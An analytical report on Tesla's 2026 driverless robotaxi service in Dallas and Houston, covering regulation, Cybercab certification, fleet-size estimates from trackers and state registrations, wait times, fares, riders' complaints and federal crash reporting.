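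TxDMV also reads the Act as letting it regulate each vehicle individually, rather than the fleet. That makes sense for a car with worn brakes, but less sense for a software fault, which may be in every car the company runs.

### Why Tesla's California cars still have drivers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service. Sierra Daily News reported that, under rules announced in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles in each phase and prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits to carry passengers in self-driving cars. It requires quarterly reports from the companies and, for driverless service, a passenger safety plan.

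Tesla has a DMV permit to test with a driver, but not the DMV's permits for driverless testing or commercial deployment. It also has none of the CPUC's four kinds of permit for self-driving passenger service, according to an AI-generated article in Chinese, 洗车日 (2026), *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*. That article is weak evidence of which permits Tesla held in December, but it fits the older records. Tesla does have a charter-carrier permit, which McLaughlin (2025), in *California Permit Lets Tesla Carry Passengers*, described as a license usually held by chauffeur services, so the Bay Area "Robotaxi" is legally a chauffeured car.

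Kothari's explanation that California's rules keep the drivers in the cars is incomplete, because Tesla had not tried to meet those rules. State records showed that it did nothing in 2025 to secure approval for driverless cars, according to MarkLines' *Tesla not taking steps toward driverless vehicle permits in California*, while Musk kept saying that a driverless service there was months away. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* put Waymo's total in the state at more than 13 million test miles. The distance is hardly an obstacle, since ten cars driving 200 miles a day would cover the 100,000 miles for both phases in 50 days. It is unclear why Tesla has not started.

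California can also intervene faster than Texas. Within days of the construction-zone incident, California's DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). In Texas, TxDMV would first have had to conclude that serious injury was likely, and then give Waymo time to fix the problem.

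### Federal standards and the Cybercab

Federal law governs how manufacturers build cars. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Here too, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency investigates if it later has doubts. The standards do not include a driving test for software either, but NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes.

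The Model Y's equipment raises no question here, even when the driver's seat is empty. The car has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and Tesla certifies it as it would any other car it sells.

The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began carrying passengers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation called an audit query the same day. The agency is examining how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and has not found a violation. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 cars. A main question is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some of the standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

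The brake standard says the brakes "shall" be activated by a "foot control", which the Cybercab doesn't have. NHTSA maintains that existing standards stay in force until it finishes rewriting them, though Tesla could reasonably argue that a foot control has no purpose in a car without a driver. The agency has begun work on eight sets of changes, including one on brake pedals. Tesla and the Trump administration want the same barriers removed but may disagree about how quickly, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

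Tesla could have asked for an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got one in July 2026 (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). But exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles a year (EVXL, *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP*, 2026), and Tesla wants to build far more Cybercabs than that. Self-certifying the car avoids the limit, but NHTSA could reject Tesla's reasoning after the cars are on the road.

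On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Among other things, it asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, which could conflict with the ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. It responded, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA had not announced a conclusion when Rivers wrote on November 6.

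The outcome could matter in Texas too, where Tesla was offering Cybercab rides in Dallas by November. A company applying for state authorization certifies that its driving system complies with federal law, including the safety standards. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab does not comply, TxDMV would have grounds to question that certification, although Tesla could reply that a missing brake pedal is a fault in the car, not the driving system.

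## How many cars were on the road, and how did the fleet grow?

Tesla started with about one car in Dallas and one in Houston. By December 4, 2026, it had 1,958 vehicles on Texas's statewide list of driverless vehicles. The list doesn't show which city a vehicle works in or whether it carries passengers, so an estimate for Dallas or Houston has to combine sightings, state records and miles driven. These suggest a few cars in each city in the spring and probably a few dozen in each by October.

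### How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars

On the launch weekend, Robotaxi Tracker showed one Tesla in Dallas, one in Houston and 46 in Austin. Only about a dozen of the Austin cars ran without a monitor, according to Axios.

Robotaxi Tracker depends on volunteers, who photograph the robotaxis they see and submit each picture with the license plate number and the area. An administrator checks the photo and the plate, looks for duplicates and then adds the car, according to the site's *Methodology*. Riders can also log their trips if they send a screenshot as proof.

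This method misses any car that nobody reports, which is a risk in a city with few riders. By May 3, riders had logged 29 trips in Dallas and 52 in Houston, according to The Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026). That is about two a day in Dallas and three or four in Houston. The true number of trips was surely higher, since most riders had probably never heard of the site, but a new car could easily have worked for days before anyone recorded it.

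The method can also count idle cars. The site's growth charts for Tesla are cumulative, so they still include cars that Tesla has since parked or moved to another city. For its Austin mileage estimates, the site treats a car as active until 30 days after its last sighting.

For Austin and the Bay Area, the site has a second method that needs no photographs. It repeatedly checks the waiting times that Tesla's app shows at fixed points, then calculates the smallest number of cars that could produce them. For example, if the app shows three minutes at two points 20 minutes apart, there must be at least two cars. As of April, the site did not collect waiting times in Dallas or Houston, so it could not use this method to check the counts there.

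A news report's fleet figure also depends on which of the tracker's totals it quotes. On May 3 the tracker listed 663 Tesla vehicles, of which 32 were unsupervised. Most of the others were in the Bay Area, where Tesla had roughly 580 cars with a driver behind the wheel.

### A few cars in each city

The unsupervised fleet in Texas grew slowly that spring. The tracker's cumulative count for Austin, Dallas and Houston together was 25 in late April, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up*. On May 3 it was 32, including five cars in Dallas and six in Houston. By the middle of May it was 39, but all the added cars were in Austin, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026).

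Fewer cars were working in any one week. In the seven days to May 26, the tracker recorded 20 unsupervised cars carrying passengers, 14 in Austin and three each in Dallas and Houston. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) treated this as a fall from the mid-May peak of 39. That is probably a misreading, because the tracker still listed 39 unsupervised cars on May 29. That total covers cars reported at any time, and only 20 of them were reported with passengers that week. The other 19 were either idle or unnoticed, so the fleet may not have shrunk.

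### Checking the tracker against official counts

City officials in Austin put Tesla's fleet there at about 50 cars, close to the tracker's count of 46. A better check became available on May 28, when Texas began requiring companies to be on a state list to operate commercially. TxDMV (2026) published the information on a public lookup page. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that the page listed 42 vehicles for Tesla and 577 for Waymo.

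The tracker listed 39 unsupervised Teslas and the state listed 42, so volunteers had found nearly all of them. The whole fleet, including cars with monitors, was larger. In mid-May the tracker listed 48 Teslas giving rides in Austin alone, more than Tesla had registered for all of Texas. Tesla probably registered only the cars it meant to run without a monitor, since the law may not require authorization for the rest.

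Dnistran (2026), in *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That*, divided the 42 cars into roughly 30 in Austin and six each in Dallas and Houston. The split is approximate because it came from the tracker, as the state doesn't give one. But it fits the earlier counts well, and six is the best figure for each city at the end of May.

The tracker was much less accurate for Waymo. It counted 16 Waymo cars in Dallas and one in Houston on launch weekend, and Dnistran wrote on that basis that Waymo's presence was "not much bigger than Tesla's". The state's figures make that very hard to believe. Waymo had said 300 of its cars were in Austin, according to The Dallas Express, which leaves 277 of the 577 for Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Some of those may have been test cars, and others may have arrived in the six weeks between the two counts. Even so, the tracker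 very probably missed most of Waymo's cars in Dallas and Houston. The site labels its Waymo data incomplete.

Avride, with 317 cars, and Nuro, with 47, also had more cars in Texas than Tesla (Quartz, 2026). Quartz's list includes companies that only test their cars, so these figures do not measure how many taxis a rider could book.

### From 42 vehicles to 1,958

Tesla's entry on the state list grew more than forty-fold in six months. These are the totals for all of Texas:

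| Date in 2026 | Tesla Model Ys | Tesla Cybercabs | Tesla total | Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 577 |
| September 3 | about 375 | 45 | about 420 | – |
| September 22 | 409 | 67 | 476 | – |
| October 21 | 362 | 449 | 811 | – |
| November 10 | – | – | 1,302 | 1,297 |
| November 17 | 734 | 773 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| December 4 | 734 | 1,224 | 1,958 | – |

The fleet grew in bursts. Tesla added 285 vehicles in the 30 days to September 22, and most of them were on the list by September 3, the day Cybercab rides began in Austin. Tesla also removed vehicles. The number of Model Ys fell by 47 between late September and October 21, then doubled in less than four weeks.

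Tesla's Texas fleet first passed Waymo's on November 10, by five vehicles. Waymo regained the lead and was 15 vehicles ahead on the afternoon of November 17, when Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y and moved back in front, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Waymo's 1,321 vehicles were 874 Jaguar I-Paces and 447 of its newer Ojai model. Its Texas fleet had more than doubled since May.

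Tesla registered its largest batch, 285 Cybercabs, on Thanksgiving, November 26, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). The listed dates are when Tesla filed its paperwork, and the 285 cars are unlikely to have begun picking up passengers on a national holiday.

### Why a registered car may not be carrying riders

Tesla evidently registered many of its Cybercabs and left them parked. A mid-November video showed more than 50 of them parked in Dallas, with more on a car transporter nearby, when the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin. Other registered cars may be on test runs, charging or under repair, and the registration list can lag behind the fleet by up to a month.

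Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, compared the list with the tracker's sightings on September 22. Of Tesla's 476 registered vehicles:

- the tracker had matched 265 to a license plate that someone had seen on the road;
- people had seen 179 in the previous 30 days;
- riders had reported only eight carrying passengers in Austin in the previous seven days.

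The last of these figures had passed 100 in early September, when Tesla invited supporters to Austin for the first Cybercab rides. Lambert interpreted the later drop to eight as a collapse in the active fleet. But the figure would also fall if fewer people reported rides, and the visitors who had been filming and reporting theirs had gone home.

Tesla's reported mileage suggests that the tracker's count of eight cars was far too low. Tesla reported that its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending October 18, 30 percent more than the week before. In February, Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles a day. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 330 cars in Austin in mid-October. Even if its mileage had risen by 30 percent in each of the four preceding weeks, it would have needed over 100 cars in the week when the tracker found eight.

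The list, by contrast, overstates the number of cars in regular use. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's best week across all its driverless markets at 558,000 miles. Even if Tesla had driven all of those miles in Texas (though it was also operating in Florida), the 811 vehicles registered on October 21 would have averaged less than 100 miles a day, about half of Waymo's average. Either many of the cars were parked, or most were driven little.

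By late November, riders had still logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). A cumulative log of sightings doesn't show how many of the others were working, but 285 of them had been registered for only three days.

Tesla's lead on the Texas list therefore doesn't make it the larger service. In October, Musk wrote that the competition with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest", in response to a chart that showed Tesla at 438,000 miles a week and Waymo at 406,000. The chart compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, seven times Tesla's best week.

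### What the mileage implies for Dallas and Houston

Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report makes it possible to estimate each city's fleet without relying on sightings. By October 18, its cars had driven 608,130 miles without a monitor in Dallas, more than anywhere except Austin. They had driven nearly 226,000 in Houston, according to IT之家's *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026).

Tesla's robotaxis averaged 3,300 miles a day in Dallas and 1,200 in Houston over the six months since the launch. If each car drove as far as a Waymo car, Tesla had an average of about 17 cars working in Dallas and six or seven in Houston, or twice as many if each drove half as far. Both fleets were much smaller than these averages in the spring, so they must have been larger than them by the autumn.

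The tracker listed 34 driverless Model Ys in Houston in late October, which is consistent with that. At Waymo's average daily mileage per car, 34 cars would have covered Houston's entire six-month mileage in five weeks, so most of them had probably arrived recently or were not working full days.

Mileage also gives a rough upper limit on the number of Tesla robotaxis in Dallas and Houston in October. Tesla's best week overall was probably the same one in which it drove 438,000 miles in Austin. If so, Dallas, Houston and the three Florida cities shared the remaining 120,000 miles, enough for about 90 cars at Waymo's average weekly mileage per car, or 180 at half that average. Nearly all the cars Tesla added to become the largest operator on the state list were therefore either in Austin or not yet on the road.

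### The larger service areas

Tesla enlarged the Dallas zone by 158 percent in August, but its size before then is unclear. If it was still 31 square miles, as in April, it grew to about 80. By November the usual figure was 150 square miles, which fits a 158 percent increase if Tesla had already enlarged the zone to about 58 square miles before August. IT之家 still gave 31 square miles in late October, which must be out of date.

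Tesla did not enlarge its Houston zone until October 26, when it grew from about 25 square miles to 254. The new zone runs from the original suburbs in the northwest to downtown and Bellaire, and reaches nearly to Missouri City in the southwest and Pasadena in the east. About 1.2 million people live in it. It surrounds most of Waymo's Houston zone, which had grown to 49 square miles, so the two services overlapped for the first time. Neither of the city's main airports is inside Tesla's zone.

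The outline of the Houston service area looks like a rocket, and Tesla announced it with the words "Houston, we have liftoff". Lambert (2026) described it as drawn for a meme. The cars did not serve the whole area. Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker and had worked at Tesla that summer, went to Houston to try the service. When he placed a pickup pin downtown, well inside the published boundary, the app rejected it. *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* reports that the app quoted about 40 minutes in the car for a two-block trip.

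McKanna said that published maps of this kind are often inaccurate in places, but that Houston's was probably the worst. One person's test shows that the mapped 254 square miles is an upper limit on where riders could get picked up, and that downtown, the most useful addition, was affected. It can't show how much of the mapped area was out of reach.

### How thinly the cars were spread

Square miles per car gives a rough idea of how far away the nearest car is likely to be. In April, Houston had one car for 25 square miles. In late October it had 34 cars for 254 square miles, or one for every 7.5 square miles.

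If cars are scattered at random over a zone, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest car is about half the square root of the area per car. At 25 square miles per car, that distance is about 2.5 miles.

| Houston | Square miles | Cars | Square miles per car | Average distance to nearest car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 18 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 2.5 miles |
| Just before October 26 | 25 | 34 | 0.7 | 0.4 miles |
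| Just after October 26 | 254 | 34 | 7.5 | 1.4 miles |

A rider in late October was a little over half as far from the nearest car as in April. But for riders who already had the service, the average distance had more than tripled overnight, because Tesla made the zone ten times larger without a matching increase in cars. They could now go to many more places, but they had to share the same cars with a much larger part of the city.

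At 20 miles an hour, a car covers 1.4 miles in about four minutes, but actual pickups would take longer because roads are not straight and some cars are always busy or charging. If half of the 34 cars were unavailable, the average distance would rise to 1.9 miles. Longer trips also lengthen waits, because a car that takes someone from Jersey Village to downtown is occupied for much longer than one that goes to the shops in Willowbrook, and it finishes at the other end of a long, narrow zone.

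With only one car in service in April, anyone who requested a ride during someone else's trip had to wait for that trip to end, so the car's distance from them hardly mattered.

### November: longer hours and the Cybercab

Tesla could also provide more service with the same cars by running them longer each day. Its Model Ys in Dallas began operating around the clock on November 11, and those in its other driverless markets, including Houston, were doing the same by the next day. In early October, service in both cities had ended at 10 p.m. If it was still starting at 6 a.m., as it did at the launch, the change extended daily service from 16 hours to 24, a 50 percent increase.

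On November 19, Dallas became the second city with public Cybercab rides, Kothari reported. Elluswamy had told investors in October that the Dallas rides would start the following month. The 200 vehicles registered two days before the launch fit that plan, though the registration list doesn't show how many went to Dallas. The Cybercab seats two, so larger groups still need a Model Y.

Tesla had also opened a separate zone of about 144 square miles in neighboring Fort Worth on November 2. When the Cybercab reached Dallas, Houston's fleet still had only Model Ys, although people had seen Cybercabs there in October, some on test drives and others parked.

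## Could people in the two cities get a ride?

In the spring of 2026, people in Dallas and Houston could sometimes get a ride if they had time to spare. Reporters and riders in both cities often found no cars available in the app, and several rides in Dallas ended a long walk from the destination. Fares were low. By the autumn Tesla had more cars in both cities, which should have made it easier to get one, but there is little sign that the routes and drop-offs had improved.

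### Reuters' test rides

The most careful account is Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, published on May 12, a little over three weeks after the launch. Reporters tried the service as ordinary customers in Dallas and Houston and tracked wait times in Austin.

The Dallas reporter wanted to go from Southern Methodist University to City Hall, about five miles south. The drive usually takes 20 minutes, mostly by freeway. He requested a ride at 4:55 on a Monday afternoon, and the app showed a message about "high service demand". He kept trying for 36 minutes before he was offered a car, which was 19 minutes away. The car drove on surface streets for nearly 35 minutes instead of taking North Central Expressway, the main road to downtown. It dropped him off at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall.

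When he started looking, Uber was offering a car in 8 minutes and a ride of 22.

| Part of the trip | Tesla | Uber's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a car | 36 minutes | – |
| Waiting for it to arrive | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Riding | 35 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Walking to City Hall | 15 minutes | – |
| Total | 105 minutes | 30 minutes |

He could have walked the whole way in about the same time. Uber's figures are estimates for a ride he didn't take. Rush-hour traffic might have made that ride slower, but hardly by 75 minutes.

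He spent 47 of those 75 extra minutes finding a car and waiting for it, a delay Tesla could fix by adding cars. The other 28 came from the slow route and the distant drop-off, which more cars would not have changed.

When the reporter pressed the support button, an agent replied that the area around City Hall was "restricted", although it was inside the service area on Tesla's published map, and that the service was still in beta testing. The problem recurred when the reporter booked rides to two other places downtown. Each time, the app set a drop-off point about 15 minutes' walk from his destination. On a trip to a farmers' market, the car stopped across a freeway from the market, and the suggested walk went under overpasses that were full of trash and smelled of urine.

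On another ride, the car failed four times to make a left turn opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs, which may have confused the software. Each time, the car went straight and circled the block with a series of right turns. It made the left turn soon after the reporter described the problem to a remote attendant.

In Houston, a second reporter tried the service on a weeknight and completed one ride. When she requested another, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and then canceled the booking. She looked for another car for 30 minutes, found none and took an Uber. Her experience is consistent with The Dallas Express's finding that Robotaxi Tracker's Houston page read "Service Unavailable" on May 3.

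### How often was a car available?

The reporter's trip to City Hall showed that the published map included places where the cars would not stop. A handful of rides is too small a sample to show how often a rider would have waited an hour, because the reporter might have picked a bad afternoon.

Even so, the test rides suggest that the service was unreliable. Reuters describes about six requests in the two cities, and two of them went badly wrong before a car arrived. If 95 percent of requests had normally produced a car promptly, two or more failures in six would happen only about 3 percent of the time. The true rate was very probably lower than 95 percent, though six requests are too few to show whether it was 80 percent or 30 percent.

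To measure a rate, someone has to check repeatedly and on a schedule, whether or not they want a ride. Reuters did this in Austin. For three weeks in April, a reporter looked up the waiting time eight times a day, from morning through evening. That makes about 168 checks:

- the wait was over 15 minutes about half the time;
- it was at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of the checks;
- in 27 percent of cases there was no car at all.

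With that many checks, the 27 percent is probably accurate to within about 7 percentage points, perhaps a little worse because checks on the same day tend to give similar results. Reuters doesn't say clearly whether the long waits include the times when there was no car. A person in Austin could get a car within 15 minutes about half the time if they do, and less than a quarter of the time if they don't. Either rate is poor for a service that had been open for ten months.

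Nobody seems to have published a similar sample for Dallas or Houston. Riders can report their waits on Robotaxi Tracker's *Live Fleet Data and Wait Times* page, but they are more likely to do so when a wait is unusual. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck* (2026) puts availability below 20 percent of operating hours but doesn't specify a city or method. That figure can't be right for Austin as a whole, where Reuters found a car in 73 percent of its checks, though it may be right for the cars without monitors.

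My best guess would have to come from the size of the fleets, and it is that Dallas and Houston were worse than Austin.

Small fleets run out of cars more easily. If each car is busy, charging or parked 70 percent of the time, a fleet of five, the number in Dallas in early May, would have no cars available about 17 percent of the time. A fleet of 50, roughly the size of Austin's, would almost never run out. Austin still ran out often, which suggests that many of its cars were not working or that the app offered only those close by.

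### Riders' accounts from launch week

The first riders' reports were mostly favorable. Alvarez described rides in the first 48 hours in both cities as smooth and assertive, with some navigation quirks but no major incidents. The main complaint was availability. Some people tried for more than 20 minutes before they could book a ride.

Chris Ramos, a Dallas rider who posts on X as TexasTSLA, told Business Insider that he waited almost two hours for a car that weekend, according to the Miami Herald. He thought the car handled city streets smoothly, but it did not turn right at a red light where that was legal, apparently because of a sign. The driver behind honked four times and went around. The car then missed an exit and ended up on a highway, where it began looking for a place to pull over while traffic passed at 80 to 90 miles an hour. A support agent came on the line, but the connection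 dropped seconds later.

Ramos also posted a video in which the car tried to leave him 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times. Support staff took over but needed several minutes to get the car to his destination. The agent asked whether Ramos could change the destination himself. In another video, the touchscreen had frozen on a message telling him to exit safely while the car was going 40 miles an hour. He covered about 11 miles in 54 minutes and paid around $18. He said he would not recommend the service to his grandmother.

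These accounts are difficult to weigh because many of the people who posted early videos were Tesla enthusiasts. With one car in each city, only an enthusiast was likely to wait two hours for a ride. People who needed to get to work gave up and took something else, so they had no ride to post about. Launch-week videos are therefore very poor evidence of how easy it was to get a car, though they are decent evidence of what happened inside one.

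Tesla enthusiasts aren't always lenient riders, either. Ramos describes himself as a four-time Tesla owner who loves "finding bugs and hacks for Teslas", so he had a reason to publish the failures. But he had them on video, and the Reuters reporter, who didn't share his hobby, had the same kinds of trouble two or three weeks later.

### Why the trips took so long

Much of the slow travel came from the cars avoiding freeways. Electrek argues that this was a deliberate safety limit, not a fault in the route planning, because mistakes at low speed do less harm. That is plausible, and such a limit could also explain why Ramos's car tried to pull over after it strayed onto a highway.

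The limit on highway use was still in place in Austin in September. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reported a rider's account of a trip to the Domain, a shopping district, that took seven times as long as it should have because the car could not use highways.

Keeping to city streets is a serious disadvantage in two cities that grew up around their freeways, though Waymo's Dallas cars did the same. One Houston ride in April covered 4.13 miles in 18 minutes, or about 14 miles an hour. At that speed, the trip of nearly 14 miles from Tesla's original Houston zone to downtown, which became possible with the October expansion, would take about an hour.

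Electrek treats the distant drop-offs as a safety limit too, suggesting that Tesla had closed off places its cars could not yet handle. The support agent's word "restricted" fits that explanation for City Hall, but the explanation doesn't fit the hotel, where the car evidently tried and failed to reach a permitted stop.

### What a ride cost

Most early reports quoted a fare of $6.15 for a 2.25-mile, seven-minute ride in Dallas. Waymo had quoted the same rider $13.93, so Tesla was 56 percent cheaper. *Tesla expands Unsupervised Robotaxi service to two new cities in Texas* (2026), from the fan site Tesla Oracle, adds a fare of $8.78 for the 4.13-mile ride in Houston.

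Both match a price list that Tesla had already introduced elsewhere. The Driven's *Tesla lifts Robotaxi prices by up to 40 pct* (2026) reported in March that Austin riders now paid $3.00 per ride plus $1.40 a mile. That formula gives both fares to the cent. The one that FOX 4 took from Tesla's website, $3.25 plus $1.00 a mile, gives too little each time:

| Ride or average | Miles | Fare | Fare per mile | At $3.00 + $1.40 a mile | At $3.25 + $1.00 a mile |
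|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, one ride | 2.25 | $6.15 | $2.73 | $6.15 | $5.50 |
| Houston, one ride | 4.13 | $8.78 | $2.13 | $8.78 | $7.38 |
| Dallas, Ramos's ride | about 11 | about $18 | $1.64 | $18.40 | $14.25 |
| Dallas, first 3 logged rides | 3.5 | $7.96 | $2.27 | $7.90 | $6.75 |
| Dallas, 29 rides logged by May 3 | 4.3 | $9.81 | $2.28 | $9.02 | $7.55 |

Taxes and fees are unlikely to explain the gap between the website's formula and what people paid, because neither a fixed fee nor a single percentage would account for both of the first two fares. More likely, Tesla charged the Austin price from the start and the website was out of date, since its rate of $1.00 a mile was the one Austin riders had paid before March.

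The average fare for the 29 rides is 79 cents higher than the Austin formula gives. Tesla may have raised its prices in late April, or riders may have logged shorter distances than they paid for.

A single fare is also a bad guide to the price, because the fixed $3.00 makes up almost half the cost of the 2.25-mile ride in the table but only a sixth of the 11-mile one. The cost per mile therefore falls from $2.73 to $1.64. The comparison with Waymo is even less reliable, because it rests on two quotes for one short trip at one moment. Tesla also changes its prices often, having started in Austin in June 2025 with a flat $4.20 per ride.

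Tesla had probably changed its fares again by September. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, describes a Cybercab ride on September 9 that cost $1.41 a mile. Under the spring formula, the $3.00 charge would push the average above $1.41 a mile on any ride shorter than 300 miles, so Tesla must have been charging less, at least for the Cybercab in its first week of public service. Autumn fares in Dallas and Houston are less well documented.

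Low fares are worth less when the trip takes so long. If the City Hall reporter had saved the $7.78 that the first Dallas rider saved compared with Waymo, he would have saved about $6 for each hour he gave up.

### From June to December

Complaints about waiting continued into the summer. Insurance Journal published *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) on June 11, when Tesla had 59 vehicles registered for all three Texas cities.

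By August, the complaints were more about the rides themselves. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* describes a trip somewhere in Texas by Reggie Overton, who calls himself a "Tesla Ambassador". The car estimated 66 minutes to reach a destination 2.3 miles away, which support told him was a bug. The estimate fell to 16 minutes on the same route, then rose to 57. The support agent could see the problem but could not reroute the car, and suggested that he leave a review. Overton's group got out and took an Uber. Tesla refunded the fare after his post about the ride had passed 630,000 views.

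Ramos was still having trouble with rides in Dallas. On August 17, a car left him three miles from where he had parked, and support told him it was at the end of its shift. At 9:30 that night, he couldn't book a trip in the app because it would run past the car's remaining service time. Two days later he took three rides. On one, the car missed the drop-off and support staff had to drive it there. On another, the car kept passing the destination until his group gave up and walked. On August 21 he filmed a Robotaxi stopped in the middle of the road and wrote, "I’m done taking these rides."

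Electrek argues that complaints like these count for more when they come from Tesla's most forgiving customers, and that there were too many of them for so few miles. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to judge. Lambert had seen about a dozen such problems in a week. Tesla's cars drove 380,000 miles without monitors from January to July, or about 12,500 a week. If half of those miles were with passengers and the average trip was 4.3 miles, as in the Dallas log, Tesla gave about 1,450 rides a week, and a dozen complaints would be less than 1 percent of them. The real share was probably higher, because most people who have a bad ride don't post about it, but nobody outside Tesla knows how much higher.

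There is little later evidence from the two cities. In October, Lambert reported a rejected downtown pickup and a 40-minute quote from Houston, which resemble the restricted area around Dallas City Hall and Overton's estimate in August. Two cases don't establish a rate, but they are recent and suggest that Tesla had not solved either problem.

Waits are more likely to have improved, though perhaps not by much. Dallas probably had a few dozen cars by October, up from five in early May, and a larger fleet makes it less likely that every car is busy. Houston had 34 in late October, up from six in early May, but Tesla had just spread them over a zone ten times larger, so the nearest car was probably farther away than in the spring. Demand may also have grown, since Tesla had added an Android app by August. Austin had far more cars than either city. A prominent Tesla enthusiast wrote on September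 14 that Cybercab waits there were "not too bad" but that Tesla needed more cars to get them down to 5 to 10 minutes consistently, according to Basenor's *Cybercab Wait Times and UX* (2026).

The November changes included running the Model Ys around the clock. This addressed a complaint that the service's closing time could leave a rider stranded three miles from his own car.

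## What crashes and driving errors have been reported?

Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes to federal regulators for the period from July 2025 through September 2026. Nearly all the published speeds were low, and other people caused half of the first 22 crashes. At least three of the 43 happened in Dallas and Houston, where the cars hit a tree stump, a metal chain and a pothole. Published accounts of the crashes mention a few minor injuries and no deaths. Five of the crashes happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely.

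### Which crashes a company must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires the companies it names to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, six days before Tesla opened its Austin service. As of May 2026, it named 106 companies. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

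A crash falls under the order if the driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A safety monitor or test driver in the car makes no difference. The deadline depends on what happened:

- **Five days** after the company learns of the crash, if someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing.
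- **The 15th of the following month** for other crashes that damaged property, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or hit something.

A Model Y scraping a pole at walking pace therefore counts, even if the repair costs $50. Tesla also has to report crashes that aren't its fault, such as a driver running into the back of a Tesla at a red light and doing $1,500 of damage.

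One significant gap in the record is that a light tap from another driver usually doesn't have to be reported. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out cases in which someone bumps a stationary car. Tesla's record therefore probably omits some bumps that other people caused, but it should include nearly all those its own cars caused.

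NHTSA defined "crash" broadly so that companies would not have to judge for themselves what counts as one. A customer's complaint or a news story starts the reporting deadline, even if the company hasn't verified it. This makes sense for an early-warning system, which is how the agency describes the order, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of how dangerous a company's cars are. NHTSA warns that it did not design the program for comparing companies.

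A report on a minor crash in Dallas on launch day would not have been due until May 15, and it would have become public some time after that because NHTSA updates its data monthly.

### Austin's record at the time of the launch

In February 2026, two months before the Dallas and Houston launch, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla had told NHTSA of 14 crashes in Austin over about eight months. The five most recent happened in December and January. Gioino (2026) listed them as collisions with a fixed object at 17 mph, a heavy truck at 4 mph, objects behind the car at 1 mph and 2 mph, and a city bus while the Tesla was stationary.

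The count had reached 15 by April, the figure that Reuters used in its May article. The extra crash was probably a January collision with a construction barricade. In the list compiled by Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, its report number is several hundred higher than those of the other January crashes, so Tesla seems to have filed it later. (Reuters describes its 15 as crashes "since August", but the number fits only if it includes the three from July 2025.)

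Three more crashes had happened by launch day but were not yet public. Drivers rear-ended two stationary Teslas in March, and a pickup truck hit a third from behind at a stop sign in early April, according to Asianet Newsable. The true total on April 18 was therefore at least 18.

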